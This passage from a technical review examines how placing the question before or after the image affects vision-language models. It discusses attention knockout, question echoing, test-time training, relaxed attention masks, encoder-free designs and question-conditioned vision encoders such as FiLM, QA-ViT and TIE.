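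Abhinandan and colleagues argue against two possible reasons for the lower scores, that the question damages the visual tokens and that it hardly affects them. They compared each visual token in layer 18 of Qwen3-VL with the same token when the model received only the image. The mean cosine similarity was 0.91 with the question last and 0.86 with the question first, and in the most affected patches it fell to 0.62.

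When the question comes last, the system prompt is the only text before the image, so it must account for the whole drop in cosine similarity from 1 to 0.91. That drop is an angle of about 25 degrees, compared with 31 degrees when the question also comes before the image. The question does change the visual tokens, but a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant causes most of the change.

To interpret the change, they used the logit lens, which passes a vector from inside the model through the model's final step, where vectors are turned into word probabilities. This shows which word the vector is closest to producing. In the living-room photograph, patches of the cat gave words such as "asleep" and "striped", and patches of the football crowd gave "soccer" and "stadium". In another example, with a question worded roughly as "Is the adult chasing the child?", putting the question first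 changed the words from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase".

Abhinandan and colleagues take this as evidence that the question steers perception, but it could equally mean that the visual tokens have copied words from the question. A patch of a running boy that gives "chase" may not have gained any information about who is chasing whom.

Their closer look at the living-room photograph also suggests that the effect depends little on which question is asked. They measured how far each of the two questions moved the visual tokens from their image-only values, and the two changes were 92–96% the same. Only about 5% of the change depended on which question came before the image, and that part wasn't concentrated on the television for the sport question or on the cat for the cat question. This is a single image, but the change looks more like a general response to having some question before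 the image than a search for the relevant object.

### Where the answer goes wrong

Abhinandan and colleagues then examined 150 cases in which Qwen3-VL answered correctly with the question last and wrongly with the question first. In the wrong runs, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.068 of its total attention across layers, compared with 0.148 in the correct runs. Its attention to the image peaked at 0.237, compared with 0.094. In 41% of the wrong runs and 2% of the correct runs, the model settled on a wrong answer before information about the question had reached the answer position.

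Because they chose these cases for their outcomes, some differences between the runs were inevitable. They therefore also ran an attention knockout on 250 yes/no cases chosen without regard to the outcome. At every layer, they blocked the answer position from attending to a chosen group of tokens, while all other tokens could still use that group. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

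| Tokens cut off from the answer position | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| The image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text of the same length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The answer depended on a direct link to whichever came last in the prompt, the question or the image, and not on a direct link to the other. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that putting the question first steers perception well but leaves the question too far from the answer for the model to use it.

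However, these 250 cases show hardly any of the gap that the experiment was meant to explain. The uncut model scored 57.6% on them with the question first and 58.8% with it last, both far below its scores on the whole benchmark.

Distance probably explains only part of the gap, because very small images would otherwise nearly close it. When Abhinandan and colleagues shrank the images to 64 visual tokens, question-first prompts still scored 5 points lower. The gap grew to 8 points at 324 tokens and then stayed about the same.

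The mask suggests another cause. When the question comes last, its tokens can gather what they need from the image, and the answer position can then take the result from them. This would explain why cutting the answer's direct link to the image did not hurt performance. When the question comes first, its tokens contain nothing about the image, so the model has to combine the question and the image in the visual tokens or in the few tokens at the end.

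*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) offers some support for this from prompts that ask several questions about one image. The experiment blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image but left their text available to the later ones. Accuracy on the later questions fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 points overall on one dataset, so question tokens collect visual information that other tokens then use. But Gemma 3 is a problem for this explanation too, because it does about as well in both orders even though its question tokens also can't use an image that comes after them.

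### Asking twice

If the model needs the question before the image to guide its processing and after the image to answer, it can have both. Abhinandan and colleagues repeated the question on each side of the image, which they call question echoing. They also tried repeating the image and the question together. The results, in per cent, for the two models they studied most closely were:

| Order | Qwen3-VL, NaturalBench | Qwen3-VL, POPE | Qwen3-VL, Winoground | Gemma 3, NaturalBench | Gemma 3, POPE | Gemma 3, Winoground |
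|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0 | 87.0 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 84.0 | 21.3 |
| Image, question | 35.1 | 89.1 | 31.8 | 22.6 | 84.5 | 20.8 |
| Question, image, question | 35.0 | 88.4 | 37.5 | 25.3 | 83.8 | 25.3 |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 25.5 | 83.4 | 31.8 |

Repeating the question adds about 27 tokens to a prompt of 2,370. Repeating the image as well nearly doubles the prompt and takes almost four times as much attention computation.

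The most useful comparison for top-down attention is between the second and third rows. In both, the question comes right before the answer, but only in the third can the visual tokens use it. The echoed prompt in the third row was clearly better on Winoground, by 5.7 points for Qwen3-VL and 4.5 for Gemma 3. On NaturalBench it made no difference for Qwen3-VL and helped Gemma 3 by 2.7 points. On the open-ended VQA v2 questions, Qwen3-VL did slightly worse with the echo (82.1%) than with the question last (83.4%). The early copy of the question hurt Qwen2.5-VL considerably on NaturalBench, where it scored 19.1% with the echo and 27.7% with the question last.

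Even the gains on Winoground may not come from question-conditioned visual tokens, because the echoed prompt also contains the question twice. Repeating a question can help text-only language models, although the evidence is mixed. Testing a prompt with both copies after the image would show how much of the gain comes from repetition alone, but Abhinandan and colleagues don't list this among their ablations.

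The ablations rule out some other explanations and show that the full question has to follow the image. Adding copies of the image to a question-first prompt raised NaturalBench accuracy only from 27.0% to about 28%, and adding up to 120 padding tokens after the question didn't raise it at all. Putting a short cue after the image instead of the full question gave 29.2%.

The paper attributes the benefit of repeating the image to the attention mask. In Qwen3-VL's language model, a patch at the top of the image can't use patches further down, but in the second copy every patch can use the whole first copy. If the mask were the main reason, Gemma 3 should gain less, because its visual tokens can already attend to one another in both directions. But on Winoground, adding the second image raised Gemma 3's score by 6.5 points over question echoing, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-VL. The second copy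 also comes after the question, so its tokens can use the question, and the design doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of processing the image twice.

Order within the repeated prompt also matters. A prompt ordered question, image, question, image scored 35.4% on NaturalBench, 2 points below the version that starts with the image, and adding one more copy of the question at the end didn't help. Abhinandan and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on prompts that put the image first.

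### Teaching a model to match its image-first answers

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same failure and tried to repair it by adjusting the model's weights. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar, whose questions were filtered to require the image; RealWorldQA, about everyday scenes; and AI2D, about diagrams. Putting the question first lowered accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by between 6 and 26 points. The largest drop was for InternVL2-8B on MMStar, from 61.6% with the image first to 35.5% with the question first. The model scored 29.2% without any image, so it got very little from the image when the question came first.

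To locate the failure, they used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another. They ran the model in both orders, copied the vector at the final position in a chosen layer of the image-first run into the same place in the question-first run, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Patching before layer 17 corrected few of the question-first errors. The share corrected rose sharply between layers 18 and 20, then levelled off. They conclude that the failure is concentrated in this narrow band of middle layers.

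The sharp rise shows only the layers at which the answer reaches the final position in a successful run. Patching replaces the vector at that position and leaves every other token as it was in the question-first run. In the early layers, the image-first run's final position hasn't yet gathered what it needs for the answer, so copying it can't help. In the last layers it practically contains the answer, so copying it must help. The question-first run might have gone wrong earlier, in how the visual or question tokens developed. Still, the finding agrees with the other study in one respect, because correcting the final position is enough to fix many errors even though the visual tokens are unchanged.

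Their repair, called test-time training, works on one question at a time:

1. Run the model in both orders and get a probability for each answer option from each run.
2. Treat the image-first probabilities as the target and measure how far the question-first ones are from them, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. Adjust the weights of a few layers of the language model to reduce that difference.
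4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for three to five adjustments in total, recomputing the target each time.
5. Answer the question, then restore the original weights before the next one.

The procedure doesn't need the correct answer. It raised InternVL2's question-first accuracy on MMStar from 35.5% to 61.5%, almost exactly the image-first score. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the largest remaining gap was for Qwen2.5-VL on RealWorldQA, at 3.7 points, down from 7.8. On MMStar, Qwen3-VL's question-first accuracy ended half a point above its original image-first accuracy.

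This is an odd remedy in practice, because it has to run the image-first prompt to get its target, and that prompt already gives the better answer. The practical gain is that the image-first answers themselves improved by 0 to 1.2 points. The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis, because it shows that small adjustments to the language model can fix most question-first errors without changing the vision encoder. The choice of layers hardly mattered. On MMStar, adjusting layers 5–9 recovered 25.2 points and adjusting layers 16–20 recovered 26.2, so the results only weakly support the idea that the fault is confined to the middle of the network.

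The gap also shrinks when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On MMStar, it was 19.0 points for the standard Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 for the reasoning version. This fits the idea that the model needs tokens that come after both the image and the question, since every word of the reasoning can use both.

### Changing the mask

Instead of moving the question, designers can relax the causal mask, which can prevent a visual token from attending to the question, to later parts of the image, or to both. Google's PaliGemma (2024) removes the causal restriction for the entire input, so visual tokens and prompt words all attend to one another, and only the answer is causal. Its vision encoder still receives only pixels, so any influence from the question begins in the language model.

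Kim and colleagues made a more limited change in their model, LLaViT. Its visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, but the question comes after them and they still can't use it. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, compared three relaxed masks on LLaVA, again with the image first. The possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Can a visual token use later parts of the image? | Can it use the question? |
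|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, image first | No | No |
| Causal mask, question first | No | Yes |
| LLaViT, and Gemma 3 with the image first | Yes | No |
| Pei and colleagues, image-only mask | Yes | No |
| Pei and colleagues, text-only mask | No | Yes |
| Pei and colleagues, full mask | Yes | Yes |
| PaliGemma | Yes | Yes |

Pei and colleagues directly tested what access to the question adds by applying their masks only when the model was answering questions, without retraining it. On one benchmark of text-rich images, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 32.0% with the ordinary causal mask and 38.5% when visual tokens could also use the question. Letting them use later parts of the image instead of the question raised the score just as much, to 38.5%, and letting them use both raised it to 40.0%.

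Most of the other changes were small, and they went in both directions. The scores mostly move in steps of half a point, as they would with 200 questions per task, so a one-point gain would be only two more correct answers. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA fell from 45.5% to 41.5% on OCR-VQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images, under each of the three masks. Both models were trained with a causal mask, so these results don't show how well a model trained with a relaxed mask would do.

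LLaViT did train with its new mask. Kim and colleagues also gave visual tokens their own matrices for computing queries, keys and values, and fed in features from three layers of the vision encoder instead of one. In ablations with the 3-billion-parameter language model, the separate matrices alone raised the average on charts and text in images from 27.4% to 30.4%. Relaxing the mask as well raised it to 31.8%, and adding the multi-layer features raised it to 32.2%. On the vision-heavy benchmarks, the separate matrices added 5.4 points and the relaxed mask another 0.7.

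The full LLaViT with 3 billion parameters slightly outscored the ordinary LLaVA with 7 billion on both groups of benchmarks. LLaViT's visual tokens are the same for every question, so a language model can get much better at visual processing without using the question to guide it.

### Models without a separate encoder

In all the models tested so far, a question placed first can act only on features that the vision encoder has already finished. In an encoder-free model, the language model receives raw patches through a simple learned map, so a question placed first could influence visual processing from the first layer, when the visual tokens still represent little more than colours and edges. This would be full question-conditioned encoding, without a special module to feed the question in.

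In Google's Gemma 4 family, the 12-billion-parameter version has no separate visual encoder and the larger 26B-A4B version has one, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026). Whether giving up the encoder is worthwhile depends on what it contributes, and two studies from November 2026 partly disagree about that.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* compared models with and without a vision encoder, training every part of each model from scratch on the same data and with the same total computation. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the version with an encoder averaged 44.4% on visual questions and the version without one averaged 39.0%. Most of the difference came from reading text and charts, where the model with an encoder scored 38.2% and the one without scored 25.2%. Across five model sizes, encoder-free models needed about three times the computation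 to match the models with an encoder.

The encoder's extra 0.4 billion parameters don't explain its advantage on their own, because enlarging the encoder-free language model by the same amount left its visual score at 38.6–38.8%. When visual tokens had their own parameters in the first eight layers of the language model, the encoder-free version scored 45.0%, as good as the one with an encoder. Putting those parameters in the last eight layers gave only 35.1%. Pretraining the encoder separately, as is done with CLIP and SigLIP, brought no advantage for the same total computation.

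Ge and colleagues measured the encoder's contribution using the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. They computed the loss on the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The difference in loss between the grey and shuffled images measures how much the model gains from the content of separate patches, and the difference between the shuffled and real images measures how much it gains from their arrangement. Reading depends on arrangement because letters have to be in order.

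The experiments used small decoders of up to about 1 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. On document images, a decoder with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder gained 0.70 nats per word token from the arrangement of the patches, while the same decoder without an encoder gained 0.06. A nat is a unit of loss, and a gain of 0.70 roughly doubles the probability of the correct token. On shuffled images, the two performed nearly equally for five of six kinds of image, so the encoder's advantage came almost entirely from handling arrangement. When the answer was a number printed in a document, the real image raised accuracy on its digits from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but by only 1.7 to 3.4 points without it.

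The two studies disagree about why the encoder helps. Ge and colleagues credit its pretrained weights, because a copy of the encoder trained from scratch did no better than a simple patch map. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* credits the dedicated parameters, because an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. Training length may account for much of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues trained their from-scratch encoder for only 8 billion tokens, while the shortest runs in the other study used the equivalent of 56 billion. Pretrained weights might help early in training, with the advantage disappearing in longer runs.

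Large encoder-free models seem to catch up, at least in part. When Ge and colleagues applied their measure to released models, Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL gained between 0.53 and 0.76 nats from the arrangement of document images, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders.

Vision-only parameters in the first layers of the language model are a promising place to use the question. They match a separate encoder's accuracy, and those layers already process words and patches together, so a question placed before the image could guide the patches without any loss of visual capacity. But neither study tested question-first prompts, and in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* the images always came before their paired text. A fair test would train three such models with equal computation: one with the question after the image, one with a copy before and a copy after, and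 one with both copies after. The third model would help separate the effect of repeating the question from the effect of question-conditioned vision.

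## Feeding the question into the layers of the vision encoder

Researchers have been feeding questions into separate vision encoders since 2017, though nobody has yet tested this in the vision-only layers of a language model. Some use feature-wise modulation, which modifies every part of the image in the same way. Others use attention, which lets each patch take in different information from the question's words.

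### Scaling and shifting channels

Each channel of a vision encoder tends to respond to a particular kind of pattern. In feature-wise modulation, a small network computes a multiplier $\gamma_c$ and an offset $\beta_c$ for each channel $c$ from the question $x$, and the feature $F_c$ becomes

$$F'_c = \gamma_c(x)\,F_c + \beta_c(x).$$

Suppose an encoder has only two channels, one for red and one for thin strokes such as handwriting. In a photograph of a market stall, the features are (4, 1) at a heap of apples and (1, 5) at the price card. For the question "How much are the apples?", the small network might produce $\gamma = (0.5, 2)$ and $\beta = (-1, -3)$. The apples' features become (1, −1) and the card's become (−0.5, 7). Many networks then set negative numbers to zero, which leaves (1, 0) for the apples and (0, 7) for the card. For "What colour are the apples?", $\gamma = (2, 0)$ and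 $\beta = (-3, 0)$ would give, after the same step, (5, 0) for the apples and (0, 0) for the card.

For each question, the encoder used the same multipliers at both places, yet one question brought out the card and the other brought out the apples. Modulation selects kinds of features, and so selects the places that contain them. But it can't separate two heaps of apples with identical features, so answering a question about the heap on the left requires features that already record position.

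De Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, applied this to ResNet-50, a pretrained convolutional network whose layers form four successive stages. Its layers use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel and then applies a learned multiplier and offset. De Vries and colleagues froze the whole network, including these numbers, and trained a small network to predict changes to them from the question:

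$$\hat\gamma_c = \gamma_c + \Delta\gamma_c(x), \qquad \hat\beta_c = \beta_c + \Delta\beta_c(x).$$

The predicted changes start close to zero, so training begins with a working encoder and departs from it only gradually.

They tested this on the first version of the VQA benchmark. A model that used the question only to weight finished features scored 58.05%. Retraining the multipliers and offsets without the question raised this to 58.98%, and predicting them from the question raised it to 60.82%. About two thirds of the gain depended on the question. Retraining the network's entire last stage without the question lowered the score to 56.91%, so extra trainable weights alone didn't help.

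Their other test was a guessing game in which the model answers yes/no questions about one object in a photograph. Given only the object's category and position, the model was wrong 21.5% of the time. Adding a cropped picture of the object, encoded in the ordinary way, raised the error to 22.55%. Question-conditioned encoding of the same crop lowered it to 19.52%, so the picture helped only when the question guided its encoding. However, the rest of the model simply joined all its inputs into one vector and passed them through a single hidden layer, and a stronger network might have got more out of the ordinary features.

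### FiLM

*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) gave feature-wise modulation its usual name, Feature-wise Linear Modulation, and showed that it works without normalisation. The model takes image features from either a frozen network or a small one trained from scratch, and passes them through four blocks of layers. The question enters the model only by modulating each of these blocks.

The model scored 97.7% on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes with questions that take several steps to answer, such as counting the objects that match another one in size. People scored 92.6%, and a model that used the question to weight finished image features over two rounds scored 76.6%. The best earlier model trained without extra supervision had scored 95.5%.

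The question affects the trained model mostly through the multipliers. When Perez and colleagues replaced a trained model's offsets with their averages, which removes the question's influence on them, accuracy fell by 1 point. Doing the same to the multipliers lowered accuracy by 65.4 points. Many multipliers were close to zero, which switches a channel off, and 36% were negative. Models trained with only multipliers or only offsets did almost as well as the full model, so a model can learn to use offsets alone.

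The learned multipliers and offsets also behave a little like word vectors. The model was trained without any cyan cubes and tended to miscount them. To approximate the values for cyan cubes, Perez and colleagues took the multipliers and offsets for "How many cyan spheres are there?", added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. This raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7% on the questions where it was possible.

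Modulating only the first of the four blocks gave 97.3%, almost as high as modulating all four. A single modulated block can evidently convey the whole question if later layers can use it. CLEVR has only a few shapes, colours, sizes and materials, however, so it tests reasoning more than the ability to keep fine detail. The result shows that modulation can deliver a question to a visual network, but not that an encoder of real photographs does worse without the question.

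### A frozen encoder beside a modulated one

*iGVLM* brought modulation to a current kind of vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, with a safeguard against damaging the pretrained encoder. The image goes through CLIP's encoder twice. One branch is plain CLIP and gives features $y_0$. In the other, the question scales and shifts the features in every layer, giving $y_x$. The language model receives

$$y = Z(\text{Norm}(y_x)) + y_0,$$

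where $Z$ is a learned matrix that starts at zero. At the beginning of training, the language model therefore gets exactly what plain CLIP would give it.

On the MMStar benchmark, this raised the average from 30.3% to 34.7% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and from 32.8% to 36.4% with a 13-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model slowed from 13.5 to 11.1 examples per second.

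Only part of the gain on MMStar comes from the question. Without modulation by the question, the larger model still scored 35.1%, keeping about two thirds of its gain. On VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind people, the whole gain depended on modulation. LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.6%, the full model 55.3%, and the model without modulation 53.5%. Removing the frozen branch lowered MMStar accuracy to 27.3%, well below the original LLaVA-1.5.

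The paper also introduces MM4, a test of whether a model can adapt to several questions about the same image. It has 180 images with four multiple-choice questions each. The scores are the number of images for which a model answers at least one, two, three or all four questions correctly. An image with three correct answers counts in the first three columns below, so adding up a row gives the model's total correct answers out of 720.

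| Model | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 3B | 165 | 130 | 82 | 27 | 404 |
| iGVLM, 3B | 164 | 124 | 78 | 29 | 395 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 157 | 113 | 61 | 13 | 344 |
| iGVLM, 7B | 161 | 109 | 58 | 17 | 345 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 161 | 113 | 77 | 18 | 369 |
| iGVLM, 13B | 161 | 117 | 71 | 23 | 372 |

The paper concludes from the stricter columns that iGVLM is more consistent across questions. Compared with LLaVA-1.5, iGVLM gets all four questions right on two to five more images, but it gets at least three right less often at every size, and its total number of correct answers is about the same or lower. Some images also have the same question twice with the options reordered, which tests how sensitive the language model is to option order more than how the encoder adapts. MM4 is a sensible idea for a benchmark, but these results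 don't show a benefit from conditioning the encoder.

### Adding the question's words to the encoder's attention

iGVLM condenses the question into one vector before it reaches the encoder, and every patch gets the same multipliers. With attention, a patch on a dog's collar can put its weight on the word "collar" while a patch on the fence puts its weight elsewhere. A designer can add new cross-attention layers for this, as SteerViT does, or put the question's words into the self-attention that the encoder already has.

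QA-ViT, by Ganz and colleagues, takes the second route. It works as follows in each of the upper layers of a frozen vision transformer:

1. A small trained network converts the question's vectors, which come from the language model's own text encoder or word embeddings, to the length of the patch vectors. Each layer has its own converter.
2. The layer's frozen self-attention runs on the patches and the question tokens together, so each patch can gather information from both.
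3. The layer keeps only the outputs for the patches, $F'$. The number of visual tokens stays the same.
4. The layer's frozen projection $\mathcal{P}$ processes $F'$, and a new projection $\mathcal{P}_g$ adds a correction:

$$F_{\text{out}} = \mathcal{P}(F') + \tanh(\beta)\,\mathcal{P}_g(F').$$

Here $\beta$ is a single learned gate value, unrelated to the offsets in feature-wise modulation. It starts at zero, and $\tanh(0) = 0$, so the new projection contributes nothing at first.

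A part that contributes nothing to the output can still learn, because training depends on how the output would change if a weight changed. The derivative of the output with respect to $\beta$ is $(1 - \tanh^2\beta)\,\mathcal{P}_g(F')$, which equals $\mathcal{P}_g(F')$ at $\beta = 0$. Suppose one entry of $\mathcal{P}_g(F')$ is 0.5, and raising the corresponding output by one unit would lower the loss by 2. The gradient for $\beta$ is then −1, and with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent moves $\beta$ to 0.01. The weights inside $\mathcal{P}_g$ can't move until the second step, because their gradient is multiplied by $\tanh(\beta)$, which is 0 in the first. If $\mathcal{P}_g$ had also started with all its weights at zero, both gradients would be zero, and neither $\beta$ nor those weights would ever move. iGVLM's zero matrix $Z$ works in much the same way, since the modulated branch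 receives a gradient only after $Z$ has changed.

In QA-ViT, the question slightly alters the image features even at the start of training, despite the gate. The frozen attention step already includes the question tokens, and attention weights sum to one, so any weight a patch gives to a question token leaves less for other patches. iGVLM, by contrast, starts training with CLIP's exact features.

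### What QA-ViT gained

Ganz and colleagues first paired a frozen CLIP encoder with Flan-T5 language models of three sizes and trained each pair with and without QA-ViT. The scores on VQA v2 and on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, were:

| Language model | VQA v2, without | VQA v2, with | Gain | TextVQA, without | TextVQA, with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.5 | 71.7 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 45.0 | 4.8 |
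| Large | 70.0 | 72.0 | 2.0 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 4.0 |
| XL | 72.7 | 73.5 | 0.8 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 2.3 |

On VQA v2, the gain almost disappears as the language model grows. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a larger language model fixes many errors on its own when the encoder has kept the relevant detail, but can't when the encoder has dropped it. They expect dropped details to be more common on TextVQA, because CLIP's training captions rarely include the text in a picture.

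The figures fit this explanation reasonably well. On VQA v2, QA-ViT removed about 16% of the errors with the smallest of three language models and 3% with the largest. On TextVQA, the benefit shrank less, from 8% to 4%. Even the largest of the three is tiny by today's standards, so if the trend continues, a much larger model might gain very little on ordinary photographs.

They also added QA-ViT to models that were already well trained. LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.8 points on VQA v2, 1.7 on TextVQA and 2.6 on VizWiz. Comparing BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP is more informative, because InstructBLIP already gives the question to the module after the encoder. With the XL language model, QA-ViT added 2.1 points to BLIP-2 on VQA v2 but only 0.3 to InstructBLIP. On TextVQA, it added 2.1 points to BLIP-2 and 1.2 to InstructBLIP. Most of QA-ViT's gain on VQA v2 therefore seems to be available by giving the question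 to a later module instead.

A control experiment trained the same system with a fixed prompt in place of the question, to test whether the gain came from having more trainable weights. With the Large language model, the fixed prompt added 0.1 points on VQA v2 and 1.1 on TextVQA, compared with 2.0 and 4.0 for the real question. Fine-tuning the entire encoder without the question changed the two scores by −0.5 and +0.2. So in this setup most of the gain comes from the question.

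### TIE and its matched baseline

The most carefully controlled study of this design comes from Meta, where Thirukovalluru and colleagues built the Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder (TIE) on top of PerceptionLM, a vision-language model whose vision encoder has 0.3 billion parameters. A frozen text encoder, T5-Large, turns the question into a sequence of vectors, which join the image patches in every layer of the vision encoder.

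TIE uses a one-way attention mask. Patches can attend to one another and to the question, but the question's vectors attend to nothing. T5 has already encoded how the words relate to each other, and updating the question's vectors further made results worse in preliminary experiments. The vectors do pass through each layer's feed-forward network, which adapts them to that layer. After the last layer, the encoder sends only the patches to the projector.

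Thirukovalluru and colleagues trained only the vision encoder and the projector, on 37 million images, and kept the language model frozen. As a baseline, they trained the same PerceptionLM further on the same batches for the same number of steps, with the same number of trainable parameters in the encoder. The released PerceptionLM with 1 billion parameters, which had finished its training on images of up to 36 tiles, averaged 53.82 when given a single tile. The further training alone raised that to 60.49, and TIE reached 62.02. TIE therefore scored 8.2 points higher than the released model, but the question accounts for at most 1.5 of those points.

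With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the average rose from 64.25 to 65.54. (The paper's text refers to nine benchmarks, but the averages cover the eight it lists.) The gains varied by benchmark. For the smaller model, DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, rose from 68.61 to 73.92, and InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, rose from 33.92 to 37.32. TextVQA didn't change, and OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, fell by 0.1. On three captioning benchmarks, where every image comes with the same request, TIE did no better than the baseline overall.

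If the capacity argument is right, gains should be larger on pages of small print, and this pattern is stronger with fewer visual tokens. TIE gained 5.3 points on DocVQA with 256 visual tokens per tile and 10.3 points, from 50.70 to 60.95, with 64. The average gain over all the question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, because most of them gained little at either token count.

More tiles help both models, since each part of the picture then gets more pixels and more tokens:

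| Maximum number of tiles | Baseline | TIE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.49 | 62.02 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 60.70 | 62.50 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 67.25 | 68.77 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 67.88 | 68.81 | 0.9 |

Thirukovalluru and colleagues emphasise that TIE with four tiles beats the baseline with eight, giving better answers from half the visual tokens. TIE with one tile also beats the baseline with two, but TIE with two tiles is nearly 5 points behind the baseline with four. The question can make up for having fewer tiles when the extra tiles would add little, but not when the model needs the extra resolution.

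For a single question, the extra memory and time that TIE needs are modest. With one tile, it uses 4.12 gigabytes of memory compared with the baseline's 3.48, takes 0.16 seconds per answer compared with 0.15, and trains in 17.5 hours compared with 14.5. TIE with four tiles and the baseline with eight both took about 44 hours to train and used similar amounts of memory, but TIE answered in 0.21 seconds and the baseline in 0.24. These timings don't include a second question about the same image, for which only the baseline could reuse its features.

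TIE also kept its advantage when trained for twice as many steps, leading by 1.1 points on a wider set of eleven benchmarks, compared with 1.2 before. With a different training set, the lead grew to 2.1 points, but more than half of that came from one benchmark, POPE, where the baseline did unusually badly.

### Most of TIE's gain survives a generic query

Thirukovalluru and colleagues then varied the text that the encoder received in both training and testing, while the language model always got the real question. "Instruction" in the table means a fixed sentence telling the model to answer the question about the image.

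| Text given to the encoder in training | Text given to the encoder in testing | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 60.49 |
| Instruction and question | Instruction and question | 62.02 |
| Instruction and question | Instruction and "Summarize the details in the image" | 61.54 |
| Instruction and question | Instruction only | 60.48 |
| Instruction only | Instruction only | 60.45 |
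| Instruction and a row of As | Instruction and a row of As | 60.29 |

The last two rows show that extra text and extra computation don't help by themselves. An encoder trained without real questions does no better than the baseline, which is strong evidence that the questions matter during training.

An encoder trained with real questions but tested with the same generic request for every image keeps 1.05 of the 1.53 points gained, or about two thirds. Its output then no longer depends on the user's question, so a system could reuse it, which is useful in long conversations about one image, as Thirukovalluru and colleagues point out. Knowing the actual question while encoding therefore adds only about half a point on average.

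One plausible reason that training with questions makes a better question-blind encoder is that questions make the learning signal clearer. When the encoder receives a question about an amount due, an error in the answer indicates which features should have been more prominent. Without the question, the same error is much harder to learn from because the encoder can't connect it to anything in particular. But better weights can't be the whole explanation, because the same trained encoder falls back to the baseline when it receives only the instruction. Thirukovalluru and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and testing. Perhaps the encoder has learned to respond to requests in the text, so a request for details makes it keep many details, while an instruction with no request gives it no guidance on what to keep.

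The average also hides differences between benchmarks. The generic query kept only about half of the gain on DocVQA (71.33, against 68.61 for the baseline and 73.92 for the real question) and slightly more than half on InfoVQA. It kept the whole gain on ChartQA and did better than the real question on VizWiz. So the real question improves on the generic query mainly on dense pages, where no general summary could hold everything.

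As with InstructBLIP, another useful test would be to give the encoder a real question about something else in the same image, while the language model gets the right one. If TIE relies on the question to choose what to encode, the wrong question should reduce performance more than the generic one. QA-ViT lacks a comparable test. Ganz and colleagues used their fixed prompt in both training and testing, so nobody knows how much of QA-ViT's gain would remain if the query were generic only at test time.

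The way the question enters the attention layers makes little difference. Giving every layer the same T5 vectors, without adapting them, lowered TIE's average to 61.87. Adding separate cross-attention layers raised it to 62.36 but added about 30% more parameters. Replacing T5 with the language model's own word embeddings, which saves memory, gave 61.42, 0.9 above the baseline. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead changes the training objective, training a text-conditioned encoder to produce embeddings that match the meaning of the answer.

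### An image generator as the encoder

Some networks condition their visual processing on text throughout. Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion learn to remove noise from images using a caption, and their image features take in information from the caption's words through cross-attention. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion as an encoder. The method adds a little noise to a photograph, runs the frozen model once with the user's question as the prompt, and extracts the features from an intermediate layer.

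The prompt alone changes these features only slightly, so Agarwal and colleagues exaggerate its effect. They compute the features with and without the prompt and move further in the same direction:

$$X = X_{\text{without}} + s\,(X_{\text{with}} - X_{\text{without}}).$$

If a feature is 1.0 without the question and 1.2 with it, a scale of $s = 4$ gives 1.8.

They combined the result with CLIP's features in LLaVA-1.5. The best version scored 30.7% on the MMVP image pairs, compared with 24.7% for plain LLaVA-1.5. Without the question in the prompt, the same combination scored 26.9%, so the question contributed 3.8 points, or about six of the 150 pairs. On other benchmarks, the question added about half a point to the NaturalBench group score, reduced the GQA score by 0.2 points, and lowered the score on a benchmark of open-ended instructions from 66.8 to 63.7.

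The more valuable finding is that the visual features can carry the prompt's words to the language model, which can then repeat them instead of describing the image. In a captioning experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave the diffusion model the correct caption as its prompt and trained only the projector between it and the language model. With strong guidance, the system did better than a CLIP-based one when it had the caption and worse when it didn't. When they gave it a photograph with the caption of an unrelated one, the language model partly reproduced the false caption. They reduced this leakage by randomly leaving out the caption during training. For question answering, they withheld the prompt entirely during the first training stage.

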